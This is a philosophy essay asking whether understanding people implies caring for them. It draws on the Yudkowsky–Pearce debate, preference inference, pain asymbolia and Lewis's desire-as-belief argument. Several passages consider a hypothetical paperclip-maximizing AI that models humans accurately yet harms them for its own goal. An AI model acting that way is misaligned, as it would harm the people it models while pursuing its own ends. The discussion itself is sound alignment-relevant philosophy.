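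In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding* (2022), Olivia Bailey argues that by taking up someone's perspective with some of its emotion, we can directly appreciate that their emotion makes sense. She calls this "humane understanding." Suppose a widow is furious because the hospital misspelled her husband's name. A friend may know that grief makes people irritable and may have expected an outburst. But in Bailey's sense, the friend understands the widow only if they see, from her perspective, why one wrong letter is an outrage. The friend can see this and still think the clerk deserves no blame.

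Bailey thinks people need others to understand them in this way for its own sake, as well as for any help that may follow. This explains why a friend's accurate prediction can be so disappointing. But it doesn't show that someone who predicted the widow's outburst lacked any information about what she would do.

### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result that gives Davidson's principle of charity a more exact form. The result concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer what people want from what they do. Because people make mistakes, the machine has to work out their goals and their irrationality at the same time.

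Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour as a policy, π, which gives their action in every situation. They suppose the observer already knows the whole policy, and so has nothing more to learn from watching. The observer tries to split the policy into a reward function *R*, which measures how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The pair fits the person's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

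Any reward can fit a person's behavior if it is paired with a suitable planner. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here. One example is a nurse who gives morphine to a patient in pain.

| How the nurse chooses | What the nurse wants | What the nurse does |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action that serves the goal best | Less pain for the patient | Gives morphine |
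| Takes the action that serves the goal worst | More pain for the patient | Gives morphine |

The two descriptions also agree about every other situation, because the reversed goal and the reversed way of choosing cancel out. If the reversed planner −*p* does with any reward what *p* does with the opposite reward, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. The second description is longer than the first by only two minus signs.

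Some absurd descriptions are probably simpler than the true one. One is that the nurse wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that the nurse's only wish, at each moment, is to do whatever the nurse does. A realistic account has to include human biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that such details make the realistic account longer, though they present this part as a conjecture. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, which depends somewhat on the programming language.

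People do manage to agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Davidson's charity is one such assumption. Anyone who assumes that people usually try to get what they want can rule out the perverse nurse.

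A person can make this assumption without adopting the nurse's values. A thief who wants to steal the morphine can assume that the nurse wants to relieve pain, and may fake an injury for that reason. The thief only needs a view about what people are likely to want, and doesn't have to approve of what the nurse wants, though the word "normative" could suggest otherwise.

An observer can therefore understand someone well enough to predict them without knowing what they want. If the observer knows the nurse's whole policy, they know how the nurse would respond to any plea, bribe or threat, and could influence the nurse without settling which description is true. But anyone who wants to help the nurse get what the nurse wants, or to prevent it, has to settle that question, because the two descriptions call for opposite actions. Looking inside the nurse's brain might provide further evidence,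 but an observer would still have to decide which processes count as wanting something and which as planning how to get it.

### When decency gets in the way

If people understand best those whose outlook they share, good people should have trouble understanding terrible ones. Adam Morton argued in *Empathy for the Devil* (2011) that they do. In his view, decent people have learned not to treat certain acts as real options, and this limits what they can imagine as well as what they do. When they try to imagine choosing to shoot a row of prisoners, they balk, and someone who did make that choice seems alien to them.

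The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of school shooters. We may read a shooter's manifesto and still not see how the motives in it could be anyone's reasons for killing children. We then fall back on a more detached explanation, such as that isolated or depressed people sometimes do these things.

Morton's argument is a problem for the idea that a shared outlook is enough for understanding. The executioner and the decent person who fails to understand him may have nearly everything in common. Both want their superiors to think well of them, worry about their children and dislike getting up early. Davidson could say that we need this common ground to identify the shooting as an intentional act, which seems right. But the common ground isn't enough for us to see how the executioner could have done it.

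The argument is even more awkward for anyone who thinks that morally better people understand others better. A second executioner might understand the first much better than a kind person could, because whatever enables him to do the job also helps him understand someone else who does it. A kind person can still understand the first executioner to some degree. Someone who once joined in tormenting a classmate because everybody else was doing it knows how hard it can become to stop, and can try to imagine the same pressure on a much larger scale, though this means drawing on a memory they would rather forget.

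## What the word "understand" means in ordinary use, and whether the dispute is verbal

People who say they can't understand an executioner seldom mean that they can't predict what he will do. One commenter in the 2013 thread thought this kind of difference in meaning explained the whole dispute. If Pearce's side wanted "understanding" to include suffering when others suffer, the commenter said, the two sides disagreed only about a word. Shminux had looked for a definition of "understanding" that would require anyone to change their goals and had found none, while one of Pearce's defenders thought it natural for the word to include empathy.

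### Combustion and feelings

A writer on LessWrong compared "I understand combustion" with "I understand her feelings". The first speaker has an explicit account of what makes things burn and the forms that burning can take. The second speaker finds the woman's feelings natural and may sense how they will develop, but may know nothing about the psychology or biology behind them.

Sometimes both kinds of understanding apply to the same thing, and people mix them up. "I don't understand art" can mean that paintings do nothing for the speaker, or that the speaker can't explain why humans like them so much, even if the speaker loves art. The writer suspected that people even mislead themselves this way, for example when they can't see why schools teach sport and so assume that they don't enjoy it.

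The senses of "understand" in "understanding combustion" and "understanding a feeling" don't neatly match Yudkowsky's and Pearce's respective positions. Someone can find a feeling natural without caring about the person who has it. A man who has often been jealous may find his rival's jealousy natural and be delighted by it. People can also predict others without an explicit theory. A mother may know from her son's footsteps on the stairs that he has failed his exam.

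In *Understanding*, Grimm (2009) sorts everyday uses of "understand" by their grammar. "Mary understands *that* her class starts in an hour" means little more than that she knows it, perhaps with less certainty. If she understands the New York subway, she grasps how its parts depend on one another. If she understands *why* a cup of coffee spilled, she should be able to say whether a harder knock to the table would have spilled it too. Someone who has only heard that a knock caused the spill may not be able to say.

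Grimm sets aside the understanding of human actions as a separate subject, but people talk about one another in much the same patterns. "He understood exactly how to hurt her" means that he knew which remark would hurt her, and doesn't suggest that he minded. In experiments published in 2016, Daniel Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo found that people require more depth of explanation to credit someone with understanding than with knowledge. So "understand" is in one way more demanding than "know", but the extra requirement is explanation, which a torturer could provide.

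Other uses support the middle position, on which understanding includes knowing what an experience is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) imagines a psychologist who has worked out exactly how Abraham Lincoln's hopes, fears and beliefs depended on one another. A long tradition in the study of history and society holds that the psychologist would still lack an important kind of understanding, namely of what it was like to be Lincoln. Similarly, a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl doesn't know what love is means that she hasn't experienced it, even if she can define the word. Critics of the tradition reply that people often live through events without being able to explain them, so reliving someone else's experience might not explain it either.

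### "An understanding person"

One of Pearce's defenders in the thread appealed to the adjective "understanding", which seems to favour Pearce. The defender said that an understanding person really empathises with other people's problems. Someone replied with the example of a woman who is very understanding because she never dismisses a problem as a whim, even when she can't relate to it. In this sense, an understanding boss needs patience more than insight. She can find a ground-floor desk for an employee who is frightened of lifts even if she has no idea why they frighten him.

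Merriam-Webster's definitions of "understand" include both being thoroughly familiar with someone's character and showing a sympathetic or tolerant attitude. German tends to separate the two. A woman can say that she understands (*versteht*) why her neighbour plays the trumpet at midnight but has no *Verständnis* for it, meaning that she won't put up with it. When a German railway company asks passengers for their *Verständnis* because a train is late, it is asking for patience, which they can give without knowing what caused the delay.

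This tolerant sense of "understand" helps Pearce less than it first appears to, because Pearce needs a sense in which kindness follows from knowing what another person's feeling is like. The boss is kind without knowing what her employee's fear is like, so her kindness can't come from that knowledge.

One way to test whether a word's meaning includes something is to deny that thing and see whether the result sounds contradictory, as "He is an orphan and both his parents are alive" does. "She understands his pain and does not care" sounds cold but makes sense. "She was very understanding about his pain and did not care" does sound contradictory, unless the speaker is being sarcastic. "She understands his pain, though she has never felt any pain herself" tests the middle position, and it is odd enough that a listener might ask what sort of understanding she could have.

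Testing whether a sentence sounds contradictory can only show what its words mean. To someone who has never studied chemistry, "The glass contains water but no hydrogen" doesn't sound contradictory, yet it can't be true. Being moved by someone's pain might likewise follow from knowing what the pain is like, even if it isn't part of what "understand" means.

### What people say about John and Anna

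Philosophers may hear such sentences in a way that suits their theories. In a study published in 2002, Shaun Nichols therefore asked 26 undergraduates without philosophical training about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has killed people for their money. John has no emotional reaction to hurting people. He says he knows it is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, and 85% said yes.

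Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated the study word for word with 93 people recruited online. Only 48% said yes, compared with 85% in the first study. Among 40 American college students, the figure was 50%. Chance would rarely produce a drop from 85% to 48%, even with so few people in the first study, so the groups probably differed in some other way too.

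Björnsson and colleagues also objected that the description of John does not rule out that he has a slight wish not to hurt people, which he easily overrides. His crimes are also so bad that participants may want to hold him responsible, and so may credit him with whatever understanding responsibility requires. They also suspected that people would say "understands" more readily than "believes".

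They therefore invented Anna, a strikingly egoistic woman who has to choose between two identical phones at the same price. One comes with a $20 donation to help starving people in Sudan. Anna classifies buying the other phone as "morally wrong", but this has no influence on which one she chooses. Each participant answered one version of the question about whether Anna sees her choice as wrong.

| Wording of the question | Participants who said yes |
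|---|---|
| Does Anna *understand* that it is wrong? | 76% |
| Does she *believe* that it is wrong? | 46% |
| Does she *herself think* that it is wrong? | 49% |

Shields (2016), in *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*, points out that this is awkward for philosophers, who usually assume that whoever knows something also believes it. He calls the pattern the factivity effect, after "factive" words such as "know" and "understand", which imply that the thing known is true. Perhaps participants who chose "understands" meant only that Anna knows what *other* people call wrong. Björnsson and colleagues tested this by telling participants that Anna always used moral words in that second-hand way. If the explanation was right, the gap between "understands" and "believes" should have grown, but it vanished. After three studies of his own, Shields concluded that the pattern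 is unlikely to be caused by the design of the experiments.

In an earlier survey, reported in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund found surprisingly little support for the best-known versions of the view that moral judgement always brings motivation. Björnsson and colleagues, including both of them, later noted that the survey's scenarios had the same weakness as John's, because the people described might still have been slightly motivated.

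These experiments concern understanding *that* an act is wrong, which Anna could do without any idea of what it is like to starve, and participants were not asked whether she understood the hunger. Even so, the results count against the idea that ordinary speakers always take "understand" to imply motivation. They seem to associate motivation more with "believe". But between a quarter and a half of the participants would not say that an unmoved person understood, so neither Pearce nor shminux could claim that everyone uses the word as they do.

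### Understanding and pardon

The French proverb *tout comprendre c'est tout pardonner* says that to understand all is to forgive all. *Excuse and justification* (Pleasants, 2021) collects statements by people who feared that understanding could lead to forgiveness. Bruno Bettelheim, a psychologist who survived the concentration camps, studied the prisoners but avoided studying the SS because he thought that understanding them fully might come close to forgiving them. In 1993, after two ten-year-old boys murdered two-year-old James Bulger, the British prime minister John Major said that society should "condemn a little more and understand a little less".

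The Italian writer Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, explained why he refused to understand the perpetrators when he answered readers' questions in the afterword to his memoir *If This Is a Man*. In the English version of those answers, *Primo Levi's Heartbreaking, Heroic Answers to the Most Common Questions*, he says that perhaps one cannot and must not understand what happened, because "to understand is almost to justify". For him, understanding a person's behaviour means "containing" both the behaviour and the person, putting oneself in that person's place and identifying with him. "Containing" is odd in English, but the Italian *comprendere*, like the French *comprendre*, means both "understand" and "include". Levi thought no normal person could identify with Hitler or Eichmann, and he found some relief in this.

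Levi wrote that if understanding is impossible, "knowledge is imperative", because what happened could happen again. He wanted everyone to know how the leaders won people over and how ordinary men came to carry out inhuman orders. Yudkowsky would count much of this knowledge as understanding. Levi also used the word somewhat differently from Pearce, who was thinking of someone who takes in a victim's pain and wants to end it. Levi feared that readers would take in a murderer's outlook and begin to find it reasonable. His sense of the word is closer to the view that making sense of people requires sharing much of their outlook.

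The historian Christopher Browning tried to imagine himself in the position of the German reserve policemen who shot Jewish civilians in Poland. He found that they could have refused without official punishment, but that the pressure to go along with the others was strong. He concluded that in their place he might have been "either a killer or an evader". Yet he insisted that "understanding is not forgiving". Levi might have agreed that the policemen were ordinary, since he thought the same of most of those who carried out the orders. But Browning put himself in the killers' place and still condemned them.

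Pleasants thinks that most of these writers fail to distinguish justifying, excusing and forgiving. To *justify* an act is to show that it wasn't wrong, as when a woman who has stabbed a man turns out to have been defending herself. To *excuse* someone is to admit that the act was wrong but blame them less, perhaps because refusing would have been very hard. Only someone who has been wronged can *forgive*. No explanation of the shootings could justify them, but Pleasants argues that one might give a reason to partly excuse the policemen. Whether it does is a moral question that Browning's evidence can help us answer but can't settle.

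### Does explaining make people lenient?

Explaining a crime might also cause people to become more lenient, whether or not they should. Miller, Gordon and Buddie (1999) reported three exploratory studies in *Accounting for Evil and Cruelty*. Participants who had to explain a harmful act before judging the perpetrator were more lenient than those who judged without explaining it first. Other participants read a psychologist's explanation. They thought the psychologist was letting the perpetrator off more when the explanation stressed the perpetrator's situation than when it stressed the perpetrator's character. But Pleasants reports that reading about the situation did not make the participants themselves any more lenient.

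Pleasants suggests that producing an explanation makes the difference, and that a few minutes' reading is too little to test what an explanation can do. He teaches a course on the Holocaust and has the impression that some students become more willing to excuse perpetrators after studying the pressures on them. The evidence is only suggestive, because he relies on impressions and Miller and colleagues called their studies exploratory.

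A later pair of experiments had similar results. In *Account-giving for a corporate transgression influences moral judgment*, 324 students either had to explain a corporation's use of child labour or only read about it, and those who explained it condemned it less. Overall, people who came up with justifications, excuses or apologies for a company became more tolerant of its conduct than people who came up with denials. Thinking up excuses for a company may lead people to judge it less harshly even if they learn nothing new about it.

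If there is such an effect, it gives some support to Pearce's side, because it suggests that trying to make sense of people can change how we feel about them. But the change favours whoever we are trying to make sense of. The students who explained the corporation's conduct became more tolerant of child labour. By the same process, a machine that spent its time modelling factory owners could become kinder to them.

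### Doing without the word

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The two sides stop using the word and try to state their disagreement in other terms. Suppose two neighbours argue about whether a tomato is a fruit. Without the word "fruit", they agree that it grows from the flower, contains the seeds and doesn't suit desserts, and they have nothing left to argue about. If the two sides in a dispute can still find a disagreement that was part of their original argument, the dispute was about more than the word.

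Two participants in the thread came close to carrying out this test by accident. A defender of Pearce said that to understand suffering "empathically" is to suffer along with the sufferer. The other participant accepted this definition and agreed that a paperclip maximizer with such understanding would prefer not to cause suffering, other things being equal, but said it might put up with the suffering to get more paperclips, as people put up with pain for things they value. The defender replied that a *rational* maximizer might realise that the suffering outweighed its own pleasure. Another commenter objected to this use of "rational", so Chalmers would have them give up that word too. They would still disagree about whether the agent would make fewer paperclips.

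The same can be done with the main dispute.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Pearce |
|---|---|---|
| Could a machine that feels nothing predict people well enough to turn them into paperclips? | Yes | Apparently yes |
| Would anything about people be missing from its picture of the world? | No | Yes, what their experiences are like |
| If it came to feel what agony is like, would it stop? | Not necessarily | Yes, if it felt everyone's agony as its own |
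| Is giving one's own pain extra weight a mistake that any good enough mind would correct? | No | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Pearce disagree about three of the four questions in the table, even though the word "understand" doesn't appear in it. Yudkowsky could agree that his machine doesn't "understand" people in Pearce's sense, and Pearce could agree that it does in Yudkowsky's, without either changing his mind about what the machine would do.

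The second question is the most likely to be verbal, because it may depend on what counts as part of a picture of the world. If Lewis was right that a machine that has never felt pain lacks only abilities, the two sides may have nothing further to disagree about. If Jackson's original argument was right, there is also a fact that the machine has failed to learn. That fact is hard to describe without phrases such as "what it is like", but being unable to rephrase the question without them doesn't show that it is empty. Chalmers allows that some concepts are too basic to put in simpler terms, and he counts consciousness among the candidates.

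Another open question is whether a machine that learns about people from examples also develops some concern for them, which its designers might not have intended. We can't answer it by analyzing what "learn" or "predict" means.

### Changing the sense halfway

Someone who is hopeful about intelligent machines might argue as follows:

1. A superintelligence would understand us.
2. Whoever really understands us sympathises with us.
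3. So a superintelligence would sympathise with us.

The first line is plausible if "understand" means being able to predict us, and the second if the word has its motivational sense, in which being moved is part of understanding. No single sense makes both lines plausible without further argument. If the word means prediction throughout, a con artist is a counterexample to the second line. If it has the motivational sense throughout, accepting the first line requires assuming that the machine will care about us, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

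The meaning of "intelligent" can shift in the same way. Bostrom uses the word to mean good at prediction and planning, while Pearce's sense also requires a grasp of what everyone feels. Someone who expects engineers to build a machine that is very intelligent in Bostrom's sense would therefore be wrong to cite Pearce as evidence that it will be kind. Pearce doesn't make this mistake himself.

Yudkowsky's side can misuse a definition too. Shminux's search through definitions was a fair answer to anyone who thought that "understanding" simply means sympathy. But even if understanding people means modelling and predicting them, and modelling isn't caring, it doesn't follow that a machine that understood us wouldn't care about us. The definition shows only that caring isn't *part* of modelling. It leaves open whether modelling people causes a mind to care about them, or gives it a reason to.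 Pleasants makes the same complaint about social scientists who insist that explaining is not excusing. They are right that the two are different, but this doesn't answer the worry that explanations will *lead* people to excuse murderers.

We can't learn from the definition of "understand" whether modelling people leads to caring about them, just as we can't learn from the definition of "smoking" that it causes lung cancer. Doctors discovered that link by comparing smokers with non-smokers, and finding out whether modelling leads to caring will require similar comparisons.

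## Is the urge to stop pain part of pain itself?

In the 2013 thread, Rob asked whether someone can undergo anguish without wanting it to stop, and whether someone can want a thing to stop yet have no tendency at all to stop it. Internalists about understanding need both answers to be no, at least for pain. If a person could be in agony and have no urge to end it, a mind might know from the inside what agony is like and still have no motive to do anything about it.

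### Mad pain

In a 1980 paper, Lewis imagined a madman who feels pain as we do, but whose pain has strange causes and effects. He gets it from moderate exercise on an empty stomach rather than from cuts and burns. It turns his mind to mathematics, and when it is intense, he crosses his legs and snaps his fingers. He has no wish to prevent it or make it stop.

Functionalists hold that a state is pain because of what causes it and what it causes. Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that this rules out mad pain. A functionalist would say that whatever the madman feels when he snaps his fingers isn't pain, because it doesn't do what pain does. A believer in qualia would say that pain is a certain feeling, and that the madman has it. The urge to stop pain is part of what makes a state pain for the functionalist, whereas a believer in qualia would say that it usually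 comes with the feeling but might be absent.

Lewis wanted to keep something of each view. He thought that human pain is whatever state typically results from injury in people and makes them groan and pull away. The madman is in that state, so he is in pain, although it has none of its usual effects in him. Lewis also held that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing, so the madman's pain hurts. Lewis denied that there was any special information about qualia, yet he still accepted that someone could be in pain without an urge to stop it. He accepted this only as an exception, because a state that nobody had ever wanted to stop wouldn't be pain.

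One objection is that whether the madman hurts shouldn't depend on other people. Lewis's theory seems to imply that if everyone except a few madmen died, the madmen's pain might stop being pain, though nothing in them had changed. The example also can't settle whether the urge to stop pain is part of pain, because Lewis stipulated that the man was in pain. Real patients who report pain but don't mind it are better evidence.

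### Patients who say it hurts and don't mind

In 1928 the psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with brain damage who hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. They called the condition pain asymbolia. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) quotes from the early case reports. One patient laughed contentedly when an examiner hurt her palm, said "oh hurts, that hurts", and held the hand out further. Another said that it hurt a bit but didn't bother him.

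In *Asymbolia for pain*, Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988) studied six more patients, all with damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain. The examiners pricked and pinched them, squeezed their tendons and threatened to stick needles in their eyes. Bain (2014) reports in *Pains that Don't Hurt* that none of the six grimaced or pulled away from the painful stimuli, and none became anxious or angry, though they sweated and their hearts sped up as other people's would.

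Three of the six patients also received electric shocks of increasing strength. On average, they called the shock painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five people without the condition. The gap between the painful and intolerable levels was more than 600% larger for the patients. This suggests they could tell roughly when a shock was painful but minded it much less.

The patients were indifferent to danger as well as pain. Most did not flinch when examiners threatened them with hammers or knives. One man recognised the horn of an approaching lorry but did not react, and was nearly run over. Others put their fingers into flames.

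This evidence is thin. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about thirty reported cases. Griffith and Kind point out that some patients said the pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. Many also had trouble understanding speech, so their answers to "Did that hurt?" are hard to interpret. Griffith and Kind conclude that these patients feel something when pricked, but that nobody has shown it to be pain.

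It is also unclear which brain damage causes asymbolia. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, tested a man they call Roger, who had lost 90% of his insula and nearly all of two other regions that researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain. He put his hand in ice-cold water four times and each time rated either how strong or how unpleasant the pain was. He gave the highest possible rating on three of the four trials. He kept his hand in the water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 for healthy men. Feinstein and colleagues add that nobody had replicated the finding of asymbolia after insula damage. Roger's case makes the usual anatomical explanation doubtful, but it doesn't show that Berthier's patients were mistaken about what they felt, because they had recently had strokes, while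 Roger's brain had had more than twenty years to adapt.

### Grahek, Klein and Bain

The philosopher Nikola Grahek believed what the patients said and described their condition as "pain without painfulness". He thought ordinary pain had several components, including a sensation that conveys where the pain is and how strong it is, and a component that makes it unpleasant and moves people to act. He argued that in asymbolia the sensation remains but the unpleasantness is gone. This explains why the patients smiled at pinpricks, but not why a man would ignore a lorry that had not yet hurt him.

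Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. His online essay *Imperativism* explains his theory that pains are commands. A sprained ankle, for example, produces a command to protect the ankle. People normally obey such commands because they accept the body's authority to give them. On his account, the patients still receive the commands but treat them like the edicts of a deposed king. Klein had a similar experience at thirteen, when he was given morphine for a broken ankle. He still felt the pain, but he no longer saw what it had to do with him, and he didn't much care about his upcoming surgery either.

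Bain agrees that a loss of care explains the lorry case, but says it doesn't explain the pinpricks. If the pain is as unpleasant as ever, a patient who doesn't care about his hand should still want the unpleasant feeling to stop. He should also say the pain is unpleasant when asked, but Berthier's patients said they didn't find it unpleasant. Bain therefore combines the two explanations. In his view, a pain is unpleasant only if the person feels the damage to their body as bad, and people can feel this only if they care about their body. He compares it to fear. If two people watch a rock fall towards a vase, perhaps only one is afraid, because only that person cares about the vase.

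All three philosophers accept that the patients feel pain and have little or no urge to stop it. If "pain" means the sensation that Grahek thought was left, the urge isn't part of it. But Pearce was talking about agony, which is extremely unpleasant. To refute him, externalists need a case of fully unpleasant pain without the urge. Grahek and Bain both deny that asymbolia is such a case. Klein's view comes closer to treating it as one, at least as Bain interprets it, but Griffith and Kind describe Klein as distinguishing pain from suffering, a further reaction to the body's command. On that reading, the patients might have the command without the suffering. If Griffith and Kind are right, the patients may not be in pain at all.

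Other cases have the same weakness. Some people who had lobotomies for chronic pain said they still felt the pain but no longer minded it. Bain notes that they winced and pulled away from new pains, so perhaps the operation had only made them less anxious about the old one. A masochist may seek out pain because it isn't unpleasant in the circumstances, or because they want something else more than they want the pain to stop.

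### Wanting, liking and bliss

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found that wanting a reward and liking it depend on partly separate systems in the brain. In some experiments, he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains. The rats no longer sought food and would have starved if nobody had fed them. Yet they still licked their lips, as other rats do, when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. In other experiments, electrical stimulation made rats eat much more with no sign that they enjoyed the food more.

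Pearce used this distinction against Yudkowsky's idea that happiness includes an instruction to want more of it. He asked whether this meant a mind without motivation could not be blissfully happy. He had heard that heroin produces bliss without desire, and he thought one could get the same result by disabling the dopamine system and applying opioids directly to the brain's pleasure centres.

Yudkowsky offered two answers, though he said he was near the limit of what he could be confident about. The first was that heroin might not produce desire while someone is on it, but remembering the bliss makes them want it again later. The second was that a person who had lost all capacity for desire, even the preference for one thought over another, would no longer be happy. Other people might envy such a person because they imagined the bliss in their own minds, where it would still be connected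 to wanting.

Pearce and Yudkowsky each made a claim that helps the other's side. If bliss can exist without desire, as Pearce suggested, a mind could know what bliss is like and have no motive to produce it. If no feeling counts as happiness unless it is connected to wanting, as Yudkowsky suggested, then perhaps no feeling counts as agony unless it is connected to wanting it to end. This makes it harder for Yudkowsky to say that an agent could have the feeling and remain indifferent. He can still reject the internalist view of understanding, since he thought an agent could know everything about happiness without feeling it.

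Pearce could reply that pain differs from pleasure because someone in agony has something to get away from, while someone in perfect bliss has nothing to change and so may want nothing. Berridge's experiments with food don't rule this out. Another participant in the thread accepted that wanting and liking are separate, but held that intense feelings are good or bad in themselves for whoever has them. That may be true, but if a feeling can be bad without producing a desire, its badness alone won't stop a machine from making paperclips.

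### Four accounts of why pain is unpleasant

Whether agony must bring an urge with it depends on what makes it unpleasant. Philosophers have proposed four main answers.

| What makes a pain unpleasant | Does whoever feels it want it to stop? |
|---|---|
| The person wants not to be feeling it | Yes, by definition |
| It commands the person to protect the body | Only if they accept the body's authority |
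| It presents damage to the body as bad | Yes, but only someone who cares about their body can feel it |
| It has an unpleasant felt quality | Usually, but the desire may be a separate response |

Heathwood (2006) defends the first answer in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*. Headaches, burns and stubbed toes feel very different from one another, and he thinks they are all pains because people don't want to be feeling them. This also explains why pain is the opposite of pleasure, since wanting a feeling is the opposite of wanting not to have it. The desire must be about the feeling for its own sake. Someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want it to sting because the sting shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting is still painful.

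On this view, nobody can be in pain without a desire for it to stop. But the sensation and the desire are separate, and a mind could have the same sensation without the desire, in which case the sensation would not be painful. Heathwood also counts simply being in favour of something as a desire, even if it is in the past and nobody can change it. This leaves the second half of Rob's question open, because a person might be against a pain in this sense without being moved to do anything.

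Many people would say that Heathwood has the explanation backwards, and that we want a burn to stop *because* it hurts. Hawkins argues in *Subjectivists Should Say* that pains do share a felt quality, unpleasantness, though it isn't a distinct sensation like the feel of velvet. In her view, this quality makes a pain bad unless the person likes or values the experience, as a runner might value the ache in her legs. If disliking a pain is a response to how it feels, a mind could conceivably have the feeling without the dislike. Defenders of Pearce would have to show that no one could feel this quality and be indifferent to it.

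In Klein's theory, the motive is part of the pain's content, which is a command. But a person can understand a command without obeying it. Griffith and Kind report that Klein compares a patient with asymbolia to someone who hears a police officer shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" and doesn't realise that the officer means them. A commenter on *Imperativism* objected on different grounds that a soldier who decides an officer has no authority can stop obeying, but a man running from a wolf on a bad ankle will go on limping however sure he is that he should ignore the pain. The commenter thought pain was more like being pushed from a plane than being ordered to jump. Klein answered that the body's authority rests on a kind of care that comes before any reasoning, so people can't easily argue themselves out of it. A machine that had never cared about a body could easily reject that authority.

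Bain's account appears to suit internalists best, since on his view an unpleasant pain motivates a person without any further desire. But it conflicts with Pearce's view that a mind would come to care because it felt agony. According to Bain, people can feel a pain as unpleasant only if they already care about their bodies. A paperclip maximizer that saw its body only as a means to paperclips might therefore be unable to feel agony, however accurately its designers copied the sensation.

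Painkillers also pose a problem for accounts like Bain's. Kinakin (2024) argues in *Essays in the Philosophy of Motivation, Normativity, and Self-knowledge* that if we treat unpleasant pain as a way of representing the world, it is hard to explain why we take them. Someone whose pain presents their ankle as damaged has a reason to rest it. A pill that only removes the pain does nothing for the damage, yet people clearly want to be rid of the feeling too.

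### Can one state both represent and move?

An idea that philosophers associate with David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, underlies several of these disagreements. The idea is that beliefs represent how things are and desires move people to change things, so a belief can't move anyone without a desire. Philosophers often explain the difference with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. A desire is like the shopper's list, because if the list says butter and his basket contains margarine, he should change what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's list, which the detective should change if it is wrong.

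A Humean can therefore object that understanding someone's pain, however thoroughly, only adds facts to the detective's list. Klein and others who think pains are commands accept part of this objection. They introduce commands because they think a mere report of damage would be, in Bain's phrase, "motivationally inert".

The internalist can answer that some states both represent the world and motivate action. Philosophers call such a state a "besire", from "belief" and "desire". Ruth Millikan gives examples from animal signals, such as a hen's food call, which indicates that there is food and brings the chicks running. Pain seems a good candidate. Someone who touches a hot pan feels where the heat is and wants to pull away, and doesn't seem to need a separate desire to connect the two.

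Humeans reply that if people can represent something without being moved by it, the representation and the motivation are separate states. A depressed father may believe as firmly as ever that he ought to play with his children but no longer want to. Asymbolia may be a similar case for pain, since the patients could often tell that a stimulus was painful but didn't pull away. If so, locating a pain and wanting it to stop are separate. But this doesn't show that the *unpleasantness* is separate from the wanting, because the patients seem to have lost both. The Humean objection is therefore stronger against the claim that knowing about pain moves people than against the claim that being in agony does.

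### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a second paper in 1996, Lewis tried to refute one anti-Humean view mathematically. On this view, wanting something is believing that it would be good, and the strength of the desire equals the degree of belief.

Let *A* be the claim that a patient's pain will stop tonight, and *G* the claim that it would be good if it did. A doctor might doubt *G* because the pain could help locate an infection. C(*G*) is the doctor's credence in *G*, or how confident the doctor is that *G* is true, from 0 to 1. V(*A*) is how desirable the doctor finds *A*, on a scale where 1 is good and 0 is not good. The view is that V(*A*) = C(*G*), whatever the doctor learns.

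1. In the version of decision theory that Lewis used, V(*A*) is the average value of the ways in which *A* might come true. It already supposes that *A* is true, so learning *A* leaves it unchanged.
2. If V(*A*) always equals C(*G*), learning *A* must leave C(*G*) unchanged too. In symbols, C(*G* | *A*) = C(*G*), which means that *A* and *G* are independent.
3. This must remain true after the doctor learns something else, such as that at least one of *A* and *G* is true.
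4. But learning this raises C(*G*) and leaves C(*G* | *A*) as it was, so *A* and *G* are no longer independent.

Suppose the doctor begins by thinking these four cases equally likely, and then learns that at least one of the two claims is true.

| Case | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The pain stops, and that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The pain stops, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
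| The pain continues, and stopping would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The pain continues, and stopping would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The doctor's credence that it would be good for the pain to stop rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But stopping is good in only half of the cases in which the pain does stop, so the doctor's desire for it to stop, V(*A*), is still 1/2 and no longer matches the belief. The two still match only in trivial cases, in which the doctor was already certain about *A* or about *G*.

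Huw Price replies that desire should match the credence that *A* is good *supposing that A is true*, or C(*G* | *A*). In the example this is 1/2 both before and after, so the proof doesn't refute his proposal. Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek recommend a different decision theory, in which the value of an act depends on what it would cause. Learning that *A* is true can then change its desirability, so the first step of the argument fails.

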